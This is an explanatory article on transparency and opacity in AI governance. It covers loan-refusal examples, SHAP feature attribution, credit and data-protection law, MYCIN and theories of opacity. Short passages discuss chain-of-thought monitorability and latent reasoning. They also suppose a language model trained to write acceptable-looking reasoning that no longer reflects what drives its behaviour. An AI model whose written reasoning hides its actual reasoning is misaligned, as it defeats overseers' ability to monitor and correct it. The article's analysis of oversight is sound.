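# Transparency and opacity in AI governance: inspecting a system's reasoning, and what happens when it cannot be inspected

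## What transparency and opacity mean for an AI system

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), transparency is the degree to which a given observer can find out how a system reaches its outputs. Opacity is the lack of transparency to that observer, whatever the cause. Both terms come up when computer systems help make decisions that people used to make alone, such as who gets a loan or whether a defendant is released on bail. People usually ask to see the system's reasoning, meaning the steps or factors that actually led to an output, rather than an explanation given afterwards. Whether anyone can meet that demand depends partly on the kind of system and who is asking, and also greatly on whether the obstacle is a lack of knowledge or secrecy.

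### A refused loan

Lending is the standard example in this field and a simple way to illustrate most of the concepts. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, trained on the records of past borrowers, that estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose a woman with a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults applies. Her estimate is 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the bank turns her down. The model only produces a recommendation, and the bank makes the decision by setting the threshold and acting on the estimate.

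She might ask to see four different things, beginning with the system's code or its weights. Code is the instructions that programmers wrote. Weights are numbers, learned in training, that determine how strongly each signal counts. White-box access means being able to examine these internal workings or the activations, which are the values that pass through the system as it handles a case. Black-box access means being able only to give the system inputs and see its outputs. Her lawyer could use it to resubmit the application with a higher income and see whether the score fell.

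She might ask for the data instead, which could mean her own file or the records of past borrowers. Her own file may contain a mistake. The past borrowers' records matter because a model trained on them can learn a pattern that nobody would defend and that isn't visible in the code. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* gives the example of risk scores in criminal sentencing that count prior arrests. Where police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores reproduce that disparity, and a defendant would not find it by reading the algorithm.

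A third request is for an explanation of this one decision. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate it with SHAP, a method that splits a prediction into a contribution from each input. The starting value, 0.4, is the model's average output. The two defaults add 0.3, the low income adds 0.2 and the stable job takes off 0.1:

0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.8

This is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output without reading the system's own steps. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually made the difference to the output. The sum above is constructed to match the output, so the match does not make it faithful. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe the results of such methods as one way of adding up the inputs to reach the model's prediction. The sum also covers only this applicant. A "global" explanation covers the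 model's behaviour across all applicants and can rank the factors differently. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, notes that income may carry half the weight in a model overall while credit history decides a particular case.

Finally, she might ask for the system's written reasoning, which exists only if the bank uses a language model, a system that reads and produces text. The model's chain of thought is the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. The applicant could read it much as she would read a loan officer's notes.

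### What there is to inspect

A rule-based program consists of instructions that a person wrote. If one instruction tells the computer to refuse anyone with two recent defaults, a person who can read the program can find the reason for the refusal.

A neural network contains no such line. It is a large set of simple arithmetic units joined by weights. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training material, but not the final values of the weights. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training procedure, which is so well understood that students in a first course often have to program parts of it, from the finished network, which is governed by more factors than anyone can survey. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026)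 argues that training is also hard to understand, because designers with full access to the process may still not understand how the network learns. The bank's engineers could therefore print every weight and still be unable to explain in human terms why the score is 0.8 and not 0.6.

Some trained models are much easier to read than others. Tajouri and colleagues give a lending formula with three terms, in which defaults raise the score by a factor of 0.5, while income and a good credit history lower it by factors of 0.2 and 0.3. Someone with modest training can see which inputs matter and whether each raises or lowers the score. Górski reports that banks tend to prefer such simpler models where they are accurate enough, so a lender's use of machine learning does not establish that its decisions are opaque.

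A language model is a neural network, and its weights are no easier to read than any other network's. Unlike other networks, it also produces a chain of thought that overseers can inspect. The chain of thought may be incomplete, because a model can also do latent reasoning, which happens in its internal numbers and never becomes text. Overseers therefore use more than one kind of evidence. Monitorability is the degree to which they can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, its written reasoning and other evidence.

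### Explanation and justification

Suppose the applicant receives a faithful explanation and learns that she was refused because of her defaults and her income. She may still think the refusal was wrong. Whether the output was right is a matter of justification, while an explanation covers only what caused it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as part of justification, which gives the main factors behind a decision and the reasons it is right and just.

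Babic and colleagues argue that transparency does not always increase trust, and that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even when nobody can explain it. They imagine a simple, public rule for allocating donated organs that weighs all the proper factors but also lowers the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car. Everyone can see how the rule works, which gives them a reason to trust it less. By contrast, doctors and patients rely on paracetamol because of clinical trials and the institutions behind them, though nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise argue that fair procedure and the chance to contest a decision depend more on understanding why the decision is correct than on seeing how an algorithm works internally.

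Górski applies the same idea to consumer credit. People expect a judge to support a judgment with the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not with a record of firing neurons. In Górski's view, a bank owes a refused applicant a similar explanation, and formulas and weights are no substitute for it.

All this is persuasive about what would help the applicant, but less so about misconduct. The bank could defend its refusal by citing her two defaults, and that defence might seem sound even if the model had marked her down for being born abroad. Babic and colleagues compare checking a model's decision to the work of an appeals judge, who asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons hold up and does not search for hidden motives. But the stated reasons for a single case seldom reveal a forbidden ground. To find it, an investigator needs either a faithful explanation or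 a comparison across many applicants.

### Transparent to whom

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that asking whether a system is interpretable makes little sense without saying to whom. They distinguish those who build a system, those who operate it, those who make decisions with it, those affected by the decisions, those whose data trained it, and those who examine it from outside. Zednik uses their loan example to show how little these people's needs overlap. A clerk must know to enter the date of birth with the year first, and a back-office employee must know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. Neither needs the code, but an engineer who has to correct the model needs to know which internal variables connect its inputs to its outputs.

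The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her and, as *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) adds, what she could do to get a different answer next time. Source code would hardly help her with either question. An auditor who checks past decisions needs the system either to have stored them with their explanations or to be able to reproduce both. Tomsett and colleagues warn that this may take considerable resources for models that keep changing. A regulator may want to know whether the model has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk.

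The public can use less detailed information than regulators or auditors. In the 2026 essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Oxford law professor Cofone proposes publishing figures on how many people in each group a system approves or rejects, giving detailed validation studies to regulators, and letting independent auditors read the code under non-disclosure agreements. Such audits are a form of confidential review, in which a court, regulator or expert bound to confidentiality inspects secret material without releasing it to the other party or the public. A model can therefore be fairly transparent to a regulator but completely opaque to a person it scored.

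These observers also have conflicting interests. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants gaming the scoring if they understand it too well.

### Two philosophical definitions

The idea that opacity is relative to an observer owes much to Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). The process is *essentially* opaque if the agent's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations and did not specify what counts as a relevant element. For AI, Zednik says that an element is, for instance, a step in turning inputs into outputs, and that it is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain the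 result, as with the effect of the two defaults on the score.

The word "every" makes the definition very strict. A regulator who lacks one relevant fact about the bank's model and an applicant who knows nothing about it both count as facing an opaque process. Humphreys says readers can define partial opacity for themselves. Governance requires such a definition because disclosure rules nearly always deal with degrees of opacity.

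Scholars also disagree about where the limits come from. Zednik takes "impossible" to mean impossible given practical limits on time, money and computing power, so better tools could reduce opacity. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to accounts that attribute opacity to the observer's shortcomings, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other causes. If so, training examiners better will not remove it.

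Creel divides up what there is to know about a computation, at three levels:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

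Transparency about a system's algorithm, its code or a particular run does not guarantee transparency about either of the others. Cosmologists who knew which model they wanted to compute ran it through two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their community had missed. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, a fault that appears in neither the algorithm nor the code. A mistyped date of birth in a loan application is a more ordinary fault of the same kind, and only a record of that particular run would reveal it.

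Neural networks don't fit this scheme neatly. In a small network, an engineer could trace how every unit responds to the woman's application and predict her score, but still not know what general rule the network follows. Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that for a long program this could take longer than a human lifetime, and that even a complete trace would leave unclear how the steps work together to produce the result.

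### Secrecy, illiteracy and complexity

Creel's analysis deliberately leaves out cases in which someone hides the information or the observer lacks the training to follow it. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, includes both among three kinds of opacity found in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring: intentional corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. The third kind occurs because training adjusts a great many quantities at once to fit the data, while people reason with a few meaningful factors at a time.

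The refused applicant could face any of the three. The bank may decline to reveal its scoring formula because the formula is a trade secret. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Or the bank may disclose the formula, but the applicant may be unable to read it. Or the model may be a large network that its own engineers cannot interpret.

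Expert interpretation can remedy illiteracy because the knowledge exists and is, in Cofone's words, "just not distributed to the people who need it". A statistician could read the three-term lending formula and tell the applicant in a paragraph what it did with her application. This costs money, and she has to trust the statistician, but no new science or change in the law is needed.

The same statistician can do far less if the bank will not release the formula, or if nobody understands the model. These are the two main obstacles to governing opaque systems. Opacity from concealment exists when someone has, or could easily get, the information that would explain the output and keeps it from the observer. The definition includes information someone could easily get because a bank that could test its model for bias in an afternoon, and chooses not to, cannot fairly claim ignorance. Opacity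 from lack of understanding exists when nobody, including the developer, can explain in human terms why the system produced the output.

One system can be opaque in both ways. If the bank keeps the weights of a large neural network as a trade secret, a court can order it to hand them over, but the applicant's expert will then find them as hard to interpret as the bank's engineers do.

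## Why inspecting reasoning became the standard remedy

In the 1970s, as lenders and governments moved their files onto computers, legislators first gave people like the refused loan applicant a right to the reasons behind a computer's output. Programs then followed written rules, so a patient employee could look up the reasoning on paper or in code. Later laws required this in much the same words, even after the programs had changed.

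The belief that institutions behave better when outsiders can inspect them is much older than computers. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* traces its modern form to the Enlightenment. Sweden gave publishers a statutory right to see government records in 1766, and Jeremy Bentham held in the 1790s that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". The laws of the 1970s applied this belief to computer files and gave the right to see them to the person affected by a decision.

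### Reasons for a refusal of credit

An American turned down for a loan in the 1960s could not tell whether the lender had relied on a mistake, on prejudice or on a sound estimate of risk. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 addressed mistakes. It required a lender that refused someone because of a credit report to say so and name the agency that supplied the report, so that the applicant could check the file. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 addressed prejudice by banning discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, along with a right to a statement of reasons. A lender who must write down a reason finds it harder to refuse someone on a forbidden ground, and the applicant learns what to correct or improve.

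Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Act, requires the lender's reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The rule about scores shows that regulators already had automated scoring in mind. Lenders used scorecards, which gave an applicant points for each fact about her and added them up. The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders get reasons from a scorecard by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed.

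Suppose the refused applicant earned 10 points for her payment record, 20 for her income and 25 for her job, while applicants who just passed averaged 45, 30 and 25. She fell short by 35 points on her payment record and 10 on her income, so the lender would name her payment record first and her income second. Many lenders still comply in roughly this way, listing up to four numbered codes with a phrase for each, such as "Balances on bankcard or revolving accounts too high compared to credit limits".

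The method works because a scorecard is a sum. Each factor adds the same number of points whatever the other factors are, so anyone with the scorecard can read off how much it contributed. (The choice of comparison group can still change the order of the reasons, and the commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants.) In a model where the effect of income depends on age, debt and forty other factors, income has no fixed contribution to read off, so somebody has to choose a method for dividing the result among the factors.

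### The French right to dispute the reasoning

In France the main worry was the state. In 1974 the press revealed SAFARI, a project that would have made all public files easy to link by using the social security number as their common identifier. According to CNIL's *Rapport de la Commission nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés* (1980), people feared that the government could organise a "hunt for the French". The government temporarily stopped departments from linking further files without the prime minister's permission and appointed a commission. The commission's 1975 report became the basis for a law of 6 January 1978, which created CNIL, the regulator that still enforces French data protection.

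In the English translation that the French Ministry of Justice approved, Section 3 of *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978) entitles any person "to know and to dispute the data and logic used in automatic processing" when someone asserts the results against them. Where the translation has "logic", the French text in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) has *raisonnements*, or reasonings. Section 2 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile, and barred public and private bodies from basing one solely on such a profile. Lanna (2026), in *France*, identifies the 1978 Act as the source of the first standards for algorithms in French public administration.

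One early complaint shows the kind of reasoning the legislators had in mind. The national health insurance fund had removed a general practitioner from its scheme because the doctor signed off more sick leave than the average for the département. CNIL examined the system, in which a computer produced quarterly tables of each doctor's activity and picked out unusual figures. A medical panel then heard the doctor and could close the case, issue a warning or send it to a joint commission. Only persistent cases ended in removal. CNIL concluded that the computer only flagged cases, so the decision did not rest solely on automated processing. Because the computer compared a figure with an average, a doctor could easily understand what it had done and answer it by pointing to unusually sick patients.

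CNIL was much less confident about complex software. In the same report it warned that an error in a purpose-built program may go undetected for a long time, however conscientious its developers are, and that repeated modifications can distort the program's logical structure. To comply with section 3, an organisation would have to keep an up-to-date description of its processing, explain it in plain language, and possibly prove what the program did or supply a trace of it. But developers put all their effort into getting the application to run and document it afterwards, and the documentation is expensive and has to continue for as long as the application is in use. CNIL expected the right to know the reasoning to be far more delicate to apply in practice than the right to see one's own data.

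These are doubts about cost and diligence. CNIL seems to have assumed that the developers could write an accurate account of the program if somebody paid them to.

### Programs that displayed their rules

Computer scientists faced a related problem in medicine, where doctors were unlikely to follow a program's advice if they couldn't check it. They responded with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best known is MYCIN, a research prototype that a Stanford group built in the early 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections of the blood and recommend antibiotics. One of its several hundred rules is roughly that if the infection is a primary bacteraemia, the sample came from a normally sterile site and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, there is suggestive evidence (0.7 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

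MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it, and asked the doctor for facts it lacked. When it asked where a sample came from, for example, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal that the rule served. After a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see a list of the rules that had led to it. These explanations were necessarily faithful to the program's reasoning, because the program displayed the same rules that it executed.

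William Clancey, who built a teaching program called GUIDON on top of MYCIN, pointed out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) that MYCIN's rules often left out the medical knowledge behind them. One rule barred the program from prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. A student who asked why would be shown the rule, but not that the drug discolours developing teeth. The display accurately showed what the program did but gave no grounds for thinking it right, a very early example of the gap between explanation and justification.

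Another teaching program, SOPHIE, explained to students how to find faults in electronic circuits. Its explanations were qualitative, but its results came from a numerical circuit simulator, so an explanation could be correct about the electronics without describing the computer's calculation. By the 1990s, researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained neural networks, which contained no rules written by programmers.

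### From the "logic involved" to the GDPR

In 1995, European legislators were dealing with national data laws that differed even though data crossed borders. The European Commission also feared that officials would give a computer's result too much weight because it looked objective. That year's Data Protection Directive took up ideas from the French law. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 12 gave them a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in processing their data, at least for decisions of that type.

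The directive did not define "logic", and for a scorecard or a set of benefit rules it hardly needed to. The European right to an explanation conflicted with trade secrecy from the start. The directive's preamble said that the right must not harm trade secrets, but that a company could not use them as a ground for refusing all information.

The EU replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and in effect from 2018. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, together with their significance and likely consequences. The word "meaningful" was new, and it shifted attention from what the organisation discloses to what the recipient can understand from it. The preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached. But the preamble is not binding, and legislators had removed the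 corresponding words from the binding articles during negotiations. *Explanation and the right to explanation* notes that lawyers disagree over whether the regulation contains such a right. The EU's Court of Justice first ruled on what "meaningful information" requires in 2025.

The regulation also covers less than people often assume. Its main duties apply only when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. If a loan officer really considers the score before deciding, those duties may not apply.

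In the same period the US defence research agency, DARPA, was planning a programme on explainable AI, which funded research from 2017. Learned models were outperforming hand-written ones, but an intelligence analyst or the operator of an autonomous vehicle couldn't tell when to rely on them. DARPA therefore wanted models that users could understand without a large loss of performance. Some of the teams it funded altered neural networks so that they learned features a person could label. Others worked on models with a readable structure from the start, and a third group treated a finished model as a black box and built a simpler one to imitate it.

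MYCIN's designers could show its reasoning by displaying its written rules. DARPA was paying researchers to find out whether they could produce anything comparable for systems that had no such rules. Within about two years, European law promised people the logic of automated decisions, and DARPA started its research programme because nobody knew how to supply that logic for the most capable systems.

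### The argument in five premises

Laws of this kind seldom spell out why seeing the reasoning should help. One can reconstruct the argument as five premises, all of which have to hold:

1. Reasoning led to the output. There were steps or factors that produced it, and they were of a kind that someone could state.
2. The inspector can get a record of that reasoning.
3. The record is true to what happened.
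4. The inspector can understand the record.
5. The inspector can act on it, for instance by appealing, repairing the system or imposing a penalty.

For a scorecard or for MYCIN, nobody had to argue for the first three. The rules were the reasoning, the operator could print them, and the computer had executed what the printout showed. CNIL's warnings already weakened the argument somewhat, because an inspector whose documentation is missing or outdated has either no record or a false one. But an organisation could fix both problems by being more careful.

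How much each premise matters depends on what the inspection is for. The refused applicant who wants to argue that the bank decided wrongly needs all five to hold. If the record is false, she will spend her appeal rebutting a reason that played no part in the decision, and even a true record does her little good if nobody has the power to reverse the refusal.

Someone looking for errors needs less. An engineer may discover that the model is wrong by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did, without seeing any reasoning. To find the cause, she needs a true record that she can understand. The fourth premise is far easier to satisfy for her than for the applicant because she is an expert.

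Inspection can deter misconduct even if most decisions are never inspected, but an official or a bank manager must expect that somebody might look, would recognise misconduct and could punish it. This depends on a truthful record, because a manager who can write the record after the event, or choose which parts to release, has little to fear from an inspector.

Inspection is also supposed to make power legitimate. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that governing power must be open to wide public knowledge and challenge, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. For this purpose, citizens need a true and understandable account of the rules they live under and some way to challenge them, but they do not usually need a record of how the system reached its decision in each other's cases.

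### Explanation and speaking up for oneself

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) makes the fullest philosophical case for such a right. One of its examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers the city fired could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

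Vredenburgh holds that a demand counts as a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, and does so better than the alternatives and without too great a burden. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to tell decision-makers about their interests and values, for instance when an agency proposes a new rule. They also need to be able to plan, which requires knowing how to qualify for a job or a loan, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities matter most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, because those at the top set the rules and often don't know how the rules affect everyone below. Vredenburgh applies the argument to bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities execute Josef K. without ever telling him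 the charge.

People need to know a rule and the main reasons for it if they are to comment on it or contest its use. To plan, they need to know what generally leads to the outcome the rule rewards. A bank might tell a refused applicant that it gives great weight to recent defaults because they predict later ones, and that people who repay on time for a certain period usually become acceptable risks.

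People with evidence of wrongdoing can sometimes contest a decision without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Although nobody had explained the rejections, his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the companies had used the tests to discriminate. Vredenburgh argues that explanations are still needed, because most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She needs the employer's reasons to see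 what is wrong with them.

This reply falls slightly short. The other applicants may lack expert help rather than an explanation, and Vredenburgh's own proposal includes free experts. The evidence might be enough for the applicant too if she had a free expert's help.

Vredenburgh considers cost the most serious difficulty. A detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to non-specialists, a simple one may leave out what matters, and tailoring one to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules, which Creel calls functional transparency.

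A description of a system's general method can be enough to reveal a mistake, without a trace of any individual case. The Australian government's programme for detecting welfare overpayments is an example. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. A seasonal worker who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for thirteen fortnights and nothing for the other thirteen would be treated as having earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. The system could then issue a debt notice for benefits the worker was entitled to during the fortnights without income.

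But this was a rule that a person had written. For neural networks, Vredenburgh relies on techniques that build a simpler model with explicit rules and check that its outputs match those of the original. As with the SHAP sum, matching outputs do not make the explanation faithful, and the two models may not match on every output. If the simple model gives the same answer in 95 cases out of 100, five people receive a rule that did not decide their case, and they may be the ones with the best grounds for complaint. Vredenburgh shows why people should want explanations, but the claim that explanations are easy to provide depends on how good these techniques are.

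Other philosophers reject the conclusion. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that no such right exists for most decisions and most kinds of explanation. They accept that explanations can sometimes be morally useful, but think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

### Seeing, understanding and acting

Ananny and Crawford criticize the last part of the argument, that seeing a system leads to understanding it and then to controlling it. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which apply even when the record is complete and true.

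Seeing inside a system is different from understanding it. People learn how a complex system behaves largely by interacting with it and watching how it responds, which they can't do with a printout of its code. When Google's photo application labelled Black people as gorillas, even engineers with total access to its design couldn't locate the problem precisely. Users had found the fault by looking at the labels. An organisation with a duty to disclose may also release so much that the important document is lost among the rest, as when it answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper.

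Time also makes inspection difficult. A program may compute a value that corresponds to someone's race, use it and discard it, so a request for documents won't produce it. Even an inspector with all the code and training data has only a snapshot of a system that continues to change, and it may be out of date by the time she reads it.

Ananny and Crawford observe that exposure changes behaviour through shame, and that some organisations have no shame to appeal to. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far survived repeated calls for openness. Transparency also leaves individuals to find and interpret the information, often with no one to discuss it with. *Transparent to whom* similarly concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. The refused applicant has only one letter, but a consumer group with a hundred such letters could look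 for a pattern and find a journalist or regulator to take it up.

Most of this evidence consists of examples and older studies of openness in organisations, and it doesn't show how often disclosure fails. Ananny and Crawford accept that outsiders may need access to a system's code to hold it to account, but argue that this is insufficient without attention to the people, institutions and data around it. Their criticism weakens the case for giving every individual a notice and relying on her to act on it. It does much less to weaken the case for inspection by a regulator with trained staff and the power to impose fines.

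### Whether people are any easier to inspect

Someone might object that nobody can read a loan officer's brain either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Psychologists have good evidence that people do overestimate this. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the experimenters suggested it.

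People explain one another's decisions by what the decision-maker believed and wanted. Like Górski, Zerilli and colleagues want algorithmic decisions to come with similar explanations, and they think regulators should prefer these to accounts of the system's internal architecture.

In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) give two arguments for a double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people do. Automated transport is one of the areas affected. The example of a driverless car that hits a cyclist makes this standard plausible. An explanation that the car "took the cyclist for a shadow" resembles what a human driver might say, but it doesn't tell the manufacturer which part failed or whether other cars with the same software will fail the same way. The manufacturer can inspect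 and repair the car's system, which nobody can do with a driver's mind.

There are other reasons to treat people and models differently. A biased loan officer affects the applicants they handle, while a biased model can affect every applicant at a bank, or at several banks that buy the same model. People also share much of their psychology, so a judge has some idea of how a witness might be mistaken or lying, whereas a model's errors may be unlike any that a person would make. But an investigator can test a model in ways that are impossible with a person, such as submitting the same application a thousand times with only the birthplace changed.

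The stockings experiment also shows that a sincere, fluent and sensible explanation can be false, which is a reason to distrust such explanations from any source. Zerilli and colleagues argue persuasively that an applicant rarely needs an account of a model's architecture. But the kind of explanation we accept from people is a poor way to detect whether a decision rested on a forbidden ground, which is why investigators of discrimination also compare how an employer treats similar applicants.

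### Which failures break which premise

Opacity mainly breaks the fourth premise when it comes from lack of understanding, and the second when it comes from concealment. Language models add new ways for the second and third premises to fail.

| Premise | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning led to the output | A trained network may contain no steps or factors that anyone could state in human terms |
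| 2. The inspector can get a record | An owner or a state withholds it, nobody kept it, or a language model does latent reasoning and writes nothing down |
| 3. The record is true | A post-hoc explanation matches the output but names the wrong factors, an owner discloses selectively, or a chain of thought leaves out what made the difference |
| 4. The inspector can understand it | The model is too complex, the disclosure too large, or the inspector lacks training |
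| 5. The inspector can act on it | No one hears appeals, the regulator has no powers, or the explanation comes too late to matter |

Fixing one premise can weaken another. A bank that replaces a page of technical detail with two plain sentences makes its explanation easier to understand but may make it less accurate. A chain of thought gives overseers a readable record that earlier neural networks never produced. But if a developer trains a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, the model's reasoning may change while its behavior stays the same.

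## Opacity because nobody understands the system

Several companies publish the full weights of their language models. Anyone who downloads them has a complete record of how the model computes its answers, but still can't say in human terms why it gave a particular one. The inspector has a true record but cannot understand it, so only the fourth of the five premises behind inspection has clearly failed.

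Each step in a neural network's computation is simple. A unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after replacing a negative total with zero. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but not why those operations lead to the behaviour they observe. A language model has billions of weights, and none of them is a rule written by a programmer. An applicant's income affects the output through a great many of these weights, which are also used to process everything else about her.

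The usual way round this difficulty is to leave the network unread and study how its output varies with its inputs.

### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution divides a single output among the inputs, or features, that went into it. SHAP, which produced the sum for the refused applicant's score of 0.8, is the best-known method. It uses Shapley values, which take their name from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. In 1953 he proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among players who had contributed different amounts. In a credit model the features take the place of the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a comparison case. The calculation has four steps:

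1. Choose a comparison case, such as an applicant whom the lender approved.
2. Replace its features with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and run the model after each replacement.
3. Credit each change in the output to the feature just replaced.
4. Do this for every possible order of replacement, and average the credits for each feature.

In symbols, with n features, the value of feature i is

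φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison case's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose a lender approves only people who have both a high income and long job tenure, and records approval as 1 and refusal as 0. An applicant with a low income and long tenure gets a 0. The lender could compare her with an approved applicant, who has a high income and long tenure, or with a new hire who has a high income but short tenure and was also refused.

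| Comparison case | Order of replacement | Income | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant (output 1) | Income, then tenure | −1 | 0 |
| | Tenure, then income | −1 | 0 |
| | **Average** | **−1** | **0** |
| New hire (output 0) | Income, then tenure | 0 | 0 |
| | Tenure, then income | −1 | +1 |
| | **Average** | **−0.5** | **+0.5** |

If the lender first replaces the new hire's short tenure with a long one, the new hire qualifies, so tenure gets +1. Replacing the high income with a low one then reverses the approval, so income gets −1. If the lender replaces income first, neither replacement changes the decision, because someone with a low income fails whatever their tenure.

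The same refusal therefore has two correct explanations. In each, the values add up to the real difference between the two outputs. But one implies that tenure played no part, and the other that it counted in her favour as much as her income counted against her. With her income, the lender would refuse her whether her tenure was long or short, so the +0.5 does not describe what would happen if her tenure changed.

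A lender could reasonably argue for comparing refused applicants only with people it approved, but the US commentary on refusal notices also allows a comparison with all applicants. Standard SHAP software makes a similar comparison by averaging over a sample of past cases. If half of that sample resembled the approved applicant and half resembled the new hire, income would get −0.75 and tenure +0.25.

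Even the way a programmer codes the data can change the explanation of a model's output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a simple model that includes gender, with a comparison case in which every feature is zero. Being male gets a value of 0 under one coding, so it seems to make no difference, but gets −10 under another. An investigator looking for sex discrimination could therefore draw opposite conclusions. Using the average person as the comparison case removes this particular problem.

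### Which comparison to use

Any lender explaining a refusal has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, and a dishonest one could choose whichever comparison gives the most innocent reason. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how much this choice affects the main reason for a refusal. They trained a model on simulated credit records and examined 400 refused applicants in each of five repetitions. They compared each applicant first with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, and then with those among them whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The main reason changed for 32% of applicants. It changed for only about 7% when they replaced the trained model with the true risks built into the simulation.

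In an extreme case they describe, an applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit. Compared with the broad sample, the overdue account added 1.87 to the estimated risk (in log-odds, the scale on which the model adds up risk), while credit use lowered it by 0.07. The more similar people had all fallen behind on an account too, but used only 27% of their credit on average. Compared with them, credit use added 1.14 and the overdue account only 0.61. A letter to this applicant would therefore emphasize late payments if it used the first comparison and borrowing if it used the second.

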